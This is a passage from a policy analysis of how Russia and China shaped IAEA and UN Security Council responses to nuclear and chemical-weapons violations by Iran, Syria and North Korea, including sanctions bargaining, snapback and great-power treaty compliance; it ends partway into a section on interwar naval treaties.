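In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Inspectors soon found a long record of undeclared work, but the IAEA Board took more than three years to report it to the UN Security Council. For most of that time Britain, France and Germany used the threat of referral to bargain with Iran. In the Paris Agreement of November 2004, Iran suspended uranium enrichment on condition that the three would not support referral. The deal collapsed in 2005, when Iran's new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, took office and Iran resumed uranium conversion, the step before enrichment.

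That September the three European governments proposed an immediate referral. Russia and China replied that the Agency could settle the matter without the Council, and the Europeans rewrote their draft. The new text found Iran in non-compliance but left the timing of any report to a later meeting. Russia tried at the last minute to remove the language that made referral inevitable, according to the German broadcaster DW. The attempt failed, and the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) records 22 votes in favour, one against and 12 abstentions. Venezuela voted against, India broke with other non-aligned states to vote in favour, and Russia and China abstained.

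Russia's official explanation, in Iran Watch's *Press Release Regarding Adoption by IAEA Board of Governors of Resolution* (2005), was that the resolution contained ambiguous assessments. Russia also cited the "good progress" that IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei had reported in correcting past failures. Critics pointed to commerce, since Russia had an $800 million contract to build Iran's first nuclear reactor and China bought Iranian oil.

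In November the Board again held off on reporting Iran, this time because Russia had offered to enrich uranium for Iran in a joint venture in Russia. Iran turned down the offer and in January 2006 began removing the Agency's seals from equipment at Natanz. This embarrassed Russia, which had put its own diplomacy behind a compromise. At a meeting in London on 30 January, Russia and China agreed to report Iran to the Council, on condition that the Council take no action before the Board met again in March.

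On 4 February 2006, Russia and China both voted for the IAEA Board resolution that reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Only Cuba, Syria and Venezuela opposed it. The drafters avoided repeating the word "non-compliance" and did not cite the Statute's article on referral. Findlay calls the wording tortuous but sees merit in it because it let the Board keep control of the case. The Security Council issued a statement in March, demanded in July that Iran stop enrichment, and imposed sanctions in December.

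Russia and China had therefore conceded the referral in stages, keeping a chance to object at each one. They had also avoided authorising force. The July resolution was based on the UN Charter's article on provisional measures, and the December one on the article that covers sanctions but not military action, so a government that voted for them could still say it had not authorised war.

### Syria: a reactor that no longer existed

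In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. In April 2008 the United States told the IAEA that the building had been an unfinished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building. They found particles of processed uranium in the soil. Syria said the destroyed building had been a missile plant and that the uranium came from Israeli bombs, but refused to show inspectors the debris or supporting documents. Israel also declined to share its evidence.

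The Agency could have demanded a special inspection in Syria, and a refusal would have strengthened the case for referral, but it never did. ElBaradei saw no clear legal basis for one, and his successor, Yukiya Amano, did not ask for one either. According to an American diplomatic cable, a British official advised Amano that with Iran still unresolved he could not "slay too many dragons at once". Western governments had also hoped for some years to draw Syria away from Iran, and ElBaradei suspected that this explained their earlier lack of interest.

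In May 2011 Amano finally reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Hibbs (2011) writes in *The IAEA and Syria* that the Agency's experts were virtually certain and that cautious lawyers had added the qualification. On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Council by 17 votes to six, with 11 abstentions. This was the narrowest margin in the table. If all 11 abstaining governments had voted no, the vote would have tied 17–17 and the resolution would have failed.

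Russia conceded that Syria might have done something wrong. Its stated objection was that the site "no longer exists and therefore poses no threat to international peace and security". Some of the governments that abstained agreed. According to Crail's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*, in *Arms Control Today*, others thought the legal case was weak because the site was only probably a reactor and the evidence came partly from foreign intelligence. Russia's argument had some force, since the Council's power to coerce depends on a threat to peace. But accepting it would reward any government that loses a secret facility and then hides the remains. Syria had never explained where its uranium came from or let inspectors examine three related sites.

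The timing also mattered, because Syrian forces were shooting protesters when the Board voted. The day before, European governments had circulated a draft Council resolution condemning the violence, which they withdrew when Russia and China threatened vetoes. In March, Russia and China had abstained on a resolution that authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO was now using that resolution to help rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Hibbs attributes Russia's vote on Syria to the Libyan campaign and to Moscow's comfortable relationship with the Syrian government. Gaddafi had also given up his nuclear programme in 2003, so the campaign gave other governments a reason to distrust promises made in return for disarmament.

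The UN Secretary-General passed the Board's resolution to the Security Council on 16 June 2011 (United Nations, *Letter dated 16 June 2011 from the Secretary-General*, 2011). The Council did nothing, and Russia did not have to cast a veto because everyone knew it would. In September 2014 Russia, with Chinese support, also tried and failed to have Syria removed from the Board's agenda. Inspectors did not take samples at the three related sites until 2024.

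### Syria's chemical weapons

Two years after opposing that referral, Russia helped disarm Syria of chemical weapons. On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government and prepared air strikes, but the British parliament refused to take part and Congress seemed reluctant to approve the strikes. Russia, which blamed the rebels, proposed that Syria hand over its chemical arsenal instead. On 14 September the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed on a plan for this, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

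The plan assigned the removal of Syria's arsenal to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The UN Security Council endorsed the plan unanimously on 27 September 2013 in Resolution 2118. Members agreed to impose coercive measures if Syria did not comply, but any measure would need another vote, which Russia could veto. The United States therefore got the disarmament it wanted without a war, and Russia kept its ally in power. By June 2014 Syria had shipped out the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared, but its declaration was incomplete, and reports of chlorine attacks had begun that spring.

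An OPCW mission could establish that chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. In August 2015 the Council, with Russia's support, created a joint OPCW and UN investigation to identify the users. The investigators concluded in 2016 that Syrian government forces had carried out three chlorine attacks and that the Islamic State group had used mustard agent in another attack.

Russia stopped cooperating once investigators had named the Syrian government. On 28 February 2017 Western governments proposed sanctions on Syrian officials and organisations linked to the attacks. The draft won the nine votes it needed, but Russia and China vetoed it. President Vladimir Putin had called sanctions inappropriate while peace talks were under way, and China said it was too early for final conclusions. In April a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and Russia vetoed a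 draft that condemned it and pressed Syria to cooperate with investigators.

The joint investigation needed the Council's consent to continue past November. Russia vetoed an extension on 24 October, two days before the investigators were due to report on Khan Shaykhun, and said members should read the report first. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for the attack there. Russia then vetoed a one-year extension on 16 November and a 30-day extension the next day, and the investigation closed.

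Russia argued that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun, had taken no samples at the air base allegedly used for the attack, and had relied on witnesses from the opposition. The complaint about site visits was accurate, though the investigators cited the danger and had samples from other sources. Western governments replied that Russia had supported the investigators until they accused its ally. Russia's voting record supports this reply, because it had agreed to extend the investigation in 2016, before the Council had to decide on punishment. China abstained on the three drafts to extend the investigation, although it had joined Russia in vetoing the sanctions.

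Britain and its allies then moved the question of blame to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. When the OPCW's full membership cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, it decides by a two-thirds majority of states present and voting, not counting abstentions. At a special session on 27 June 2018, it voted by 82 to 24, or 77 per cent of the votes cast, to let the OPCW identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia and China opposed the decision. Russia said that the OPCW was taking over a power that belonged to the Security Council, and China objected to settling such a question by majority.

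The new team issued its first report in April 2020 and held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in 2017. The following year the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, one of the penalties that Wasil and colleagues mention in their case study. The 2018 vote shows that states can move the job of naming a violator out of the Council. They could not move the Council's power to impose sanctions, and losing its voting rights at the OPCW had little effect on the Syrian government while Russian aircraft were defending it.

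### The Iran file after the war

In November 2011, five months after opposing the Board's resolution on Syria, Russia and China voted with the United States for another Board resolution criticising Iran. In 2015 they helped negotiate the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, under which Iran limited its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018. When the Board next criticised Iran, in June 2020, Russia and China voted no, and they have opposed every such resolution since. In June 2024 they cast the only votes against a resolution that only asked Iran to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024).

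The evidence against Iran had become more detailed by then. According to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, the Agency reported in May 2025 that three of the four sites it was investigating had belonged to an organised secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance but left referral to a second resolution, as it had in 2005. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the 12-day war by bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Iran's foreign ministry called the Board's finding a pretext for the attack.

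Inspectors have had no access to key Iranian facilities since then, and a second war began on 28 February 2026, Al-Monitor reported. In June 2026 the Board called on Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. On 9 September the Board reaffirmed its earlier findings and referred them to the Council with the Director General's latest report, while explicitly supporting a diplomatic settlement, according to IntelliNews (2026). One of the 35 members could not vote because it owed the Agency money. Iran rejected the resolution's legal basis.

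That week American forces had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran had struck American targets in Jordan. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that inspections were impossible while the fighting continued. The referral therefore recorded a violation that inspectors could not investigate further and sent it to the Security Council, where Russia and China could veto any response. CTV News judged specific UN penalties unlikely for that reason. European governments had already used the snapback clause to restore older UN sanctions in September 2025, although Russia and China deny that those sanctions are in force.

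### How well do the explanations fit?

Ties to the accused would explain China's vote on North Korea and Russia's on Syria, and perhaps American leniency towards South Korea. They don't explain why the Soviet Union co-sponsored the 1991 resolution against Iraq, which had bought Soviet arms over two decades, or why Russia and China voted to report Iran in 2006. Ties are also hard to measure separately from the votes, and the explanation is circular if an analyst judges two governments to be close partly because one protects the other.

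The value of trade and arms sales is easier to check, but it would have predicted that Russia would oppose referral in 2006. Russia already had the reactor contract, and in December 2005 it agreed to sell Iran air-defence missiles worth about $700 million, yet it voted for referral two months later. Commercial interests may have affected the terms, since the Council's first sanctions did not cover the Russian reactor. Iran's supply of attack drones for the war in Ukraine, which critics of Russia's recent votes point to, began in 2022 and can't have caused the change, because Russia was already voting against the Board's resolutions in 2020.

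Clear evidence seems to matter most to governments with no strong interest in the accused. Romania and Libya confessed, which left no grounds for dispute, while the words "very likely" in the finding on Syria gave 11 governments a reason to abstain. Evidence seems to matter much less to the accused's patron. China opposed the resolution on North Korea after seeing the satellite images, and Russia rejected the findings on Khan Shaykhun. According to UNIDIR's history, member states did not openly challenge the Agency's technical findings in any of the eight cases up to 2020, even when they disagreed about what to do. But Hibbs reports that ambassadors from some non-aligned governments described most of the abstentions on Syria as a vote of no confidence in Amano and his inspectors.

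Russia and China often say they fear licensing a war, and they have grounds for it. The United States and Britain cited old Council resolutions to justify invading Iraq in 2003, and both Russia and China believed that NATO had abused the 2011 resolution on Libya. This fear could explain the Syrian vote of 2011 and the careful wording on Iran in 2006. But it does not easily explain China's opposition in 1993, which came before either precedent, or the votes on Iran in 2006 and November 2011, which came after Iraq and Libya respectively. In 2013 the fear of war gave Russia a reason to support a Council resolution, which was its best way to stop an American attack. In 2026 a no vote could not prevent a war that had already begun, though it could deny the attackers some legitimacy.

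A more promising explanation is that the outcome depends on what the violator's patron is offered in return. Russia and China accepted Iran's referral in 2006 when they could control its timing and limit its consequences, and Russia accepted Syria's disarmament when the United States gave up its air strikes. Nobody offered Russia anything comparable over the bombed reactor or the chlorine attacks. Russia and China also changed their votes on Iran after the United States abandoned the 2015 bargain, a withdrawal they blame for the crisis. This explanation is hard to confirm because rejected offers often leave no public record, and some of the blocked cases may have included a generous one.

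Russia was usually willing to work with the United States at the UN between 1991 and 2006, but by 2020 it usually wasn't. Findlay charts a steady fall in support for non-compliance findings, from 31 votes on Iraq to 17 on Syria, and links it to growing politicisation of the Board. The trend is less steady than in his chart. He counts the 22 votes of September 2005 but not the 27 of February 2006, and support later rose from 19 votes in June 2025 to 23 in September 2026.

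The best comparison is between Iran in 2006 and Iran in 2026, since the accused country and much of the alleged secret work were the same. The evidence was at least as good the second time, so weaker proof cannot explain why Russia and China went from supporting referral to opposing it. Nearly everything else had changed, including their ties with Iran, their relations with Washington, the fate of the 2015 nuclear deal and the presence of war, so no one can tell from these two cases which change was decisive.

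The other cases don't settle the question either, because there are too few of them. Five explanations that can each be present or absent allow 32 combinations, but the table has only seven rows, covering six countries. Of those countries, only North Korea, Iran and Syria ever divided the great powers. The chemical weapons votes add less evidence than they seem to, because they involve the same patron and the same client during a single war.

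The sample also leaves out violations that never reached a vote. An IAEA Director General can settle a suspected breach privately with the government concerned, and Findlay shows that officials weighed how much support a request for a special inspection in Syria would get. If officials expect a great power to object, they may not bring the case.

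## How do great powers weaken sanctions they have voted for?

Russia and China voted for four rounds of UN sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, and for every round on North Korea between 2006 and 2017. In most cases they had first negotiated weaker terms, and they could weaken the measures again when governments applied them. Weakening sanctions attracts less criticism than vetoing them, and it lets a great power tell both the sanctions' supporters and their target that it helped them.

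Governments rarely publish early drafts, so outsiders usually cannot tell what a great power removed. The Iran negotiations are an exception because diplomats described or leaked successive versions.

### Iran: four rounds of bargaining

| Resolution | What the sponsors first wanted | What the Council adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 1737, December 2006 | Travel ban, asset freeze, broad embargo on nuclear and missile goods | Monitoring of travel, asset freeze, embargo on a shorter list of goods |
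| 1747, March 2007 | Bans on officials' travel and on arms sales to Iran | Requests for "restraint" on both, and a binding ban on Iran's own arms exports |
| 1803, March 2008 | Restrictions on two large Iranian banks | A request for "vigilance" over the banks, and a first binding travel ban on a few officials |
| 1929, June 2010 | Full arms embargo, ban on new energy investment | Embargo on most heavy weapons, with energy and the central bank mentioned only in the preamble |

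The Council adopted its first round of sanctions almost five months after it demanded, in July 2006, that Iran stop enriching uranium. Russia's main commercial concern was the power reactor it was building at Bushehr. The European draft of October exempted the reactor's construction but not the delivery of its fuel, according to Reuters' *Russia's proposals on Iran gut Euro text* (2006). Russia wanted the Council to delete every mention of Bushehr, along with the travel ban and the asset freeze. It also wanted all the sanctions to expire after three months unless the Council voted to renew them.

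A leaked American cable, US Mission to the UN's *Cablegate* (2006), records the meeting of 3 November at which Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, presented these changes. He argued that goods safe enough for Bushehr were safe enough for other peaceful projects, so the embargo should cover only the sensitive steps in making nuclear fuel. The American ambassador, John Bolton, replied that Russia's text was at least 135 degrees away from what senior officials had agreed. Churkin and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Guangya, answered that those officials had only discussed the matter and that only foreign ministers had made agreements. Wang complained that the Europeans had borrowed too much from the resolution on North Korea, which the Council had passed three weeks earlier.

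The Europeans then rewrote the list of banned goods. Their December draft no longer treated light-water reactors, the type Russia was building at Bushehr, as sensitive, so the project needed no exemption. Security Council Report's *Update Report No.4* lists other concessions made since the October draft. The sponsors left out drones with a range under 300 kilometres, softened the ban on specialised training and gave Iran 60 days instead of 30 before the next report on its compliance. They also dropped any statement that Iran threatened international peace, which Russia feared might serve as a pretext for wider action. AFP's *Russia welcomes amended European sanctions, objects to travel ban* (2006) quotes Churkin as saying that the draft now absorbed "the Russian philosophy".

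In the last days before the vote, the sponsors replaced the travel ban with a list of people whose travel governments should monitor. This was a concession to Russia, according to The Washington Times (2006). But Russia had to accept the asset freeze, and the sanctions had no expiry date.

Three months later the six negotiating powers (the five permanent members and Germany) accepted smaller steps in return for faster agreement, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2007). In Resolution 1747 the Council obliged Iran to stop exporting arms but only called on other governments to show restraint in selling it heavy weapons. Russia, which had agreed in 2005 to sell Iran air-defence missiles, could lawfully keep selling arms to Iran.

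The Security Council creates a legal duty when it "decides" that states shall do something, but lawyers usually read "calls upon" as a recommendation. Arms Control Association's *Security Council Broadens Iran Sanctions* notes that the clauses in Resolution 1747 on arms sales to Iran and new loans to its government were not binding for this reason. In 2008 the Council also "called upon" states to inspect the cargo of two Iranian carriers, but only if they had reasonable grounds for suspicion.

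But the Council often followed its softer requests with bans. *Analyzing the New UN Sanctions Proposal on Iran* (Clawson, Singh and White, 2010) describes requests for "vigilance" as compromises over activities that some of the six powers wanted to ban and others did not. Such requests covered more activities than the bans did. The Council asked for vigilance over officials' travel in 2006 and restraint in 2007, and banned some officials from travelling in 2008. It asked for restraint in arms sales in 2007 and banned most heavy weapons in 2010. Russia and China therefore gained a year or more before the travel ban and three years before the arms ban.

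In April 2010 the draft of the fourth sanctions resolution on Iran included a ban on new investment in Iranian oil and gas, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2010). By 18 May, when the six powers circulated an agreed text, energy appeared only in the preamble, which gives the Council's reasons but imposes no duties. The New York Times (2010) reported that the United States had also moved the mention of Iran's central bank to the preamble, to win Chinese and Russian support. American and European officials thought even a passing mention might give them a legal basis for blocking transactions with the bank later.

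China had a direct interest in the energy clause. Iran was its third-largest source of imported crude oil, and Chinese state companies wanted to invest there. International Crisis Group's *The Iran Nuclear Issue* (2010), which draws on interviews in Beijing, describes China's approach as "delay and weaken". In January 2010, China sent a mid-level official to a meeting of senior diplomats, so the others had to postpone serious talks on sanctions. Whenever Western pressure increased, Iran hinted that it might accept a proposal to swap its enriched uranium for reactor fuel. It did this six times between November and early February, and China followed with calls for more diplomacy within four days on average.

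Delay also gave the United States time to offer China an incentive by encouraging Arab states to sell it more oil. The United Arab Emirates agreed to raise its exports to China from 50,000 barrels a day to between 150,000 and 200,000. Crisis Group predicted in February 2010 that China would not stand alone against a resolution if Russia supported one, but would reject broad energy sanctions. Both predictions proved correct in June.

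Russia also received a concession when the United States lifted its domestic sanctions on several Russian organisations, including the state arms exporter, on 21 May. Security Council Report noted that officials from both countries had reportedly said the draft would not stop Russia's suspended sale of air-defence missiles to Iran. President Dmitry Medvedev nevertheless cancelled the sale in September 2010, going further than the wording of the resolution seemed to require, and Russia revived it only in 2015.

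States without a veto had much less success. In 2007 South Africa, then an elected member, proposed suspending all sanctions for 90 days and deleting the arms ban. The six powers accepted only minor changes from South Africa, Indonesia and Qatar, but all three still voted for the resolution. In 2010 Brazil and Turkey voted against the fourth round of sanctions because they had just negotiated a fuel swap with Iran, but the resolution passed by 12 votes to two, with Lebanon abstaining. South Africa's requests went further than Russia's, which may explain part of the difference, but the sponsors could also pass a resolution without South Africa's vote.

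### North Korea: stricter texts with gaps

The sanctions on North Korea began in a similar way and became much stricter. The table shows the main changes in three areas.

| Resolution | Cargo inspections | Coal exports | Oil imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1718, October 2006 | Requested | No limit | No limit |
| 1874, June 2009 | Requested where there is suspicion; at sea, only with the consent of the ship's flag state | No limit | No limit |
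| 2094, March 2013 | Required where there is suspicion | No limit | No limit |
| 2270, March 2016 | Required for all cargo to or from North Korea | Banned, except for "livelihood purposes" | Ban on most aviation fuel |
| 2321, November 2016 | Same | Livelihood exports capped at 7.5 million tonnes or about $401 million a year, whichever is lower | Same |
| 2371, August 2017 | Same | Banned | Same |
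| 2375, September 2017 | Same | Banned | Refined products capped at 2 million barrels a year; crude frozen at its current level |
| 2397, December 2017 | Seizure of suspect ships in port also required | Banned | Refined products capped at 500,000 barrels a year, crude at 4 million |

The Council passed Resolution 1718 five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. China voted for it, but its ambassador, Wang Guangya, then told the Council that China did not approve of inspecting North Korean cargo and had reservations about the clause requesting it. Because the clause was only a request, China broke no rule by ignoring it. In 2009, according to Crisis Group, China again sought to delay and weaken the text of a new resolution. That resolution still had some effect. Clawson and colleagues mention a ship that apparently turned back to North Korea to avoid inspection.

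Seven years later, in Resolution 2270, the Council required inspections and banned North Korean coal exports, but an exemption limited the ban's effect. A country could keep buying the coal if its own government judged that the trade served only people's livelihoods and did not pay for weapons. China bought nearly all of the coal, and its imports rose by about 15 per cent in 2016, to some 22 million tonnes.

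The November 2016 cap removed most of China's discretion. It allowed one million tonnes for the last month of the year, but China imported about two million, saying it had needed time to put the rule into effect. In February 2017, China suspended imports for the rest of the year. The livelihood clause had therefore kept the trade open for about a year.

Russia obtained an exemption for Russian coal that it shipped by rail to the North Korean port of Rajin for export. The exemption stayed in place even after the UN Security Council banned all North Korean coal exports in 2017.

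Oil was probably China's strongest means of pressure on North Korea, and China was reluctant to use it fully. After North Korea's sixth nuclear test, on 3 September 2017, the United States circulated a draft resolution with a complete oil embargo, an asset freeze on the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, and authority to use force when inspecting certain ships at sea. The resolution the Council adopted eight days after the test contained none of the three. The crude oil limit of December 2017 was roughly what analysts believed China was already sending through its pipeline, so it mainly prevented an increase, though the cap on refined products was a real reduction.

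In the same December resolution, the Council said it would restrict oil further if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea did so in 2022, and the United States proposed cutting the crude limit to 3 million barrels and the refined limit to 375,000. The other 13 members supported the draft, but Russia and China vetoed it. Both had voted for the 2017 resolution, but nothing obliged them to vote for the new limits.

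### What happens after the vote

Each sanctions regime has a committee of all 15 Council members, which interprets the rules, grants exemptions and adds names to the blacklist. It decides by consensus, so any member can place a "hold" on a proposal, often without giving a public reason. This gives even an elected member something like a veto for its two years on the Council. The committee for Iran had the power to blacklist companies that helped others evade the sanctions, but Clawson and colleagues found in 2010 that it appeared never to have used it. They described the committee as inactive and short of resources.

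Holds helped undermine the oil cap. Governments had to tell the North Korea committee how much refined oil they supplied to the North, and supplies had to stop when the reported total neared 500,000 barrels. But smugglers who transferred fuel between ships at sea did not report it. In July 2018 the United States told the committee that such deliveries had already broken the cap and asked it to order a halt. Russia and China put the request on hold and asked for more evidence. They had some reason to be cautious about American intelligence, but the delay was enough to keep the trade open because the cap applied to a single year.

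National governments can also interpret the terms of sanctions loosely. The Security Council banned sales of luxury goods to North Korea in 2006 but let each country decide what counted as a luxury. On Iran, according to Crisis Group, China ensured that each state could decide which technologies were sensitive enough to withhold. The Council also ordered countries to send North Korean workers home by December 2019, but some workers stayed in Russia on student or tourist visas.

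These techniques differ in how long they last and how easily others can see them. Delay only postpones sanctions, and softer verbs left room for stricter ones later. Exemptions and shorter lists lasted longer because each protected a particular trade that a veto holder cared about. The light-water exemption was still in the 2008 resolution on Iran, according to a United Nations summary. Holds and lax application are the hardest to expose because the great power can point to its vote for the sanctions.

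### How an outside option changes the bargain

A veto holder can lead a sponsor to propose much weaker sanctions than the sponsor wants. Suppose 0 means no sanctions and 10 means a full embargo. The sponsor wants 10, while the veto holder prefers 2 and dislikes an outcome more the further it is from 2 in either direction. If negotiations fail and no one imposes anything, the outcome is 0, two points from the veto holder's preference. The veto holder will therefore accept any text up to 4, which is also two points away. A sponsor that knows this will propose 4.

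Suppose the sponsor and its allies can credibly impose sanctions at level 6 without the Council. If the Council doesn't agree on a text, the veto holder ends up four points from its preferred outcome, so it will accept a text as strict as 6. The table gives the strictest text it will accept for other outside options.

| Level the sponsor can reach without the Council | Strictest text the veto holder accepts |
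|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 |

A weak outside option weakens the sponsor's position in the Council. If the sponsor can reach only 2 alone, the veto holder is satisfied with failure and has no reason to accept anything stricter. The outside option improves on the original limit only when it exceeds 4.

The sponsor could get sanctions at level 6 without a resolution. It may still want one, because a resolution binds every UN member and spreads the burden. If acting alone is as bad for the sponsor as losing one point of strictness, it would accept a text as weak as 5, and the bargain should fall between 5 and 6.

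Erik Voeten's *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) models the Council as a bargain in which a superpower can act without its approval, alone or with allies, and other permanent members cannot easily stop it. A credible threat to act without authorisation can lead them to accept resolutions they would otherwise reject. On this view, Russia or China may vote for a resolution only because the alternative is worse.

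The Iran sanctions partly fit the model. The United States had banned most of its own trade with Iran in the 1990s, so by 2006 it had little left to threaten except penalties on foreign companies, many of them European. The Council's texts from 2006 to 2008 were therefore modest. By 2010 the United States and the European Union were both preparing much stronger measures, and the Council's text became stricter too, though not as strict as theirs. Crail reported that on 17 June, eight days after the vote, EU leaders announced plans to ban new investment in Iran's oil and gas industry. Russia and China had just removed that ban from the UN text.

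The UN Security Council's resolution on Iran sanctions made it easier for countries to impose stronger sanctions of their own. The US defence secretary, Robert Gates, said it would give them a "legal platform" for going well beyond it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Security Council approves new, 'binding' Iran sanctions*. American officials had often described this as one of their aims, because some European governments found it easier to act after a UN vote.

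Suppose the allies could bring sanctions to level 5 without a resolution, but any resolution would let them go three points beyond its text. If no resolution passes, sanctions end up three points above the veto holder's preferred level, so it will tolerate a final level as high as 5. Because the allies would add three points to any text, it should accept one no stricter than 2. A veto holder that cares about the total should therefore resist even mild wording that would help others go further.

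Russia and China accepted such wording, including the preamble's references to energy and the central bank. They may have cared less about the total cost of the sanctions than about who would bear it. A European investment ban applied to European companies, and Chinese companies could compete for the contracts the Europeans gave up.

China lost that advantage after the United States passed a law in December 2011 threatening sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil, unless their countries significantly reduced their purchases. China cut its imports and received an exemption in June 2012. The EU stopped buying Iranian oil in July. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to just over one million in 2013. The United States and Europe had restricted Iran's oil sales outside the Council, after Russia and China kept such restrictions out of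 its resolutions.

The 2017 sanctions resolutions on North Korea also fit the model. The United States penalised a Chinese bank that June and threatened to penalise others, and President Donald Trump was talking about war. China then accepted limits on coal, textiles and oil that it had long resisted. But North Korea also carried out its largest nuclear test on the day China opened a summit of emerging powers in Xiamen, and China's anger at North Korea may have mattered as much as American pressure.

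### Ending and restoring the machinery

The effect of a veto depends on what happens if the Security Council does nothing. A sanction without an expiry date continues until the Council votes to lift it, so any permanent member can keep it in force. If a sanction needs regular renewal, any permanent member can end it by vetoing the renewal. This explains why Russia wanted the first Iran sanctions to expire after three months, which would have let it end them with a single veto.

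In 2024 Russia used its veto to shut down the panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. The sanctions have no expiry date, but the panel, which the Security Council created in 2009, needed its mandate renewed every year. Its experts, who included Russian and Chinese nationals, investigated violations and published reports that governments and banks used to identify smugglers. On 28 March thirteen Council members voted for renewal, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The panel closed on 30 April.

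Russia said that the panel had become biased and that the sanctions no longer suited the situation. It had offered to support renewing the panel if the sanctions also had to be renewed every year, which would have let it end them with a later veto. Western governments refused. They pointed out that the panel had been investigating Russia's purchases of North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, which violated an arms embargo that Russia had voted for.

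In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the panel's work. In its first report, in May 2025, the team estimated that North Korea had sent Russia up to nine million artillery and rocket rounds and at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024. The second, in October 2025, covered North Korea's hacking and the computer workers it uses abroad to earn money. Russia cannot close the team or delay its reports. But the team has no UN mandate, so other governments have no duty to answer its questions. Its 11 members are all American allies or close partners, which makes its findings easier for Russia and China to dismiss.

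The snapback clause for Iran let a permanent member use its veto to restore sanctions instead of weakening them. When the Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal in Resolution 2231, it ended its earlier sanctions but allowed for their return. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of significant non-performance by another. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, for example because a permanent member vetoed the resolution, the old sanctions returned. The snapback option was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

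The United States tried to use the clause in 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected the attempt because they no longer regarded the United States as a participant. The United States announced that the sanctions were back in force, and almost every other government ignored the announcement.

Britain, France and Germany, which were still participants, gave notice on 28 August 2025. Ten days later South Korea, as president of the Council, introduced the required draft to continue the sanctions relief but delayed the vote during negotiations, according to Security Council Report (2025). On 19 September four members voted for the draft, nine voted against and two abstained. Russia and China then proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

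Russia and China declared the procedure invalid. They argued that the three European governments had failed to keep their side of the deal and had skipped its dispute process. In October they joined Iran in telling the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired with all its provisions. Their position resembles the one European governments took against the United States in 2020, but it is weaker because the three European states had never left the deal and a majority of the Council had voted against continuing sanctions relief.

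Russia and China can weaken the revived sanctions by refusing to recognise them. The measures depend on a committee and a panel of experts that had lapsed with the deal, and Security Council Report noted before the vote that some analysts expected the two countries to oppose restoring both bodies. Because such committees choose their officers and act by consensus, the two can obstruct this one without a veto. They can also tell their customs officers and arms exporters that no embargo exists.

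The return of sanctions had clearer effects elsewhere. The EU restored its ban on Iranian oil and its freeze on the central bank's assets within two days, and Iran's currency fell to a record low. But American sanctions had covered Iran's oil and banks since 2018, so the UN measures added little direct economic pressure, and China kept buying most of Iran's oil exports. The return of sanctions also damaged cooperation on inspections. Iran had agreed with the IAEA on 9 September on terms for resuming them, but in October its foreign minister said the agreement no longer applied. The war that began in February 2026 makes it impossible to separate the later effects of the sanctions from those of the fighting.

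Even a fully applied snapback would have restored only what the Council had agreed between 2006 and 2010. The revived resolutions still contain the exemption for light-water reactors, the non-binding requests for vigilance, and the references to energy and the central bank that Russia and China had confined to the preamble. The two countries could not veto the return of the sanctions in 2025, but they kept these earlier concessions.

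## What happens when the accused state is a great power?

Russia and China were deciding another state's punishment when they bargained over Iran and North Korea. When a great power is the accused, its accusers seldom go to the UN Security Council, because a permanent member can veto measures against itself. Instead, they complain in private, publish their findings or leave the treaty. Each of the four sets of treaties in the table bound great powers directly and led to at least one serious accusation.

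| Treaty | What it restricted | On-site inspection | Where a party could complain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties of 1922, 1930 and 1936 | Size, guns and tonnage of warships | None | Talks between the parties | Japan gave notice in 1934 and left at the end of 1936 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All germ weapons | None | Consultation, then the UN Security Council | Still in force |
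| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1988 to 2001 | A joint commission | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range nuclear warheads, missiles and bombers | Up to 18 a year by each side | A joint commission that decided by consensus | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |

### Warships without inspectors

The Washington Naval Treaty let Britain and the United States each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers. Japan could keep 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five governments agreed not to start building any new battleships or battlecruisers for ten years. They had to tell each other the weight and dimensions of every replacement, but nobody had the right to check.

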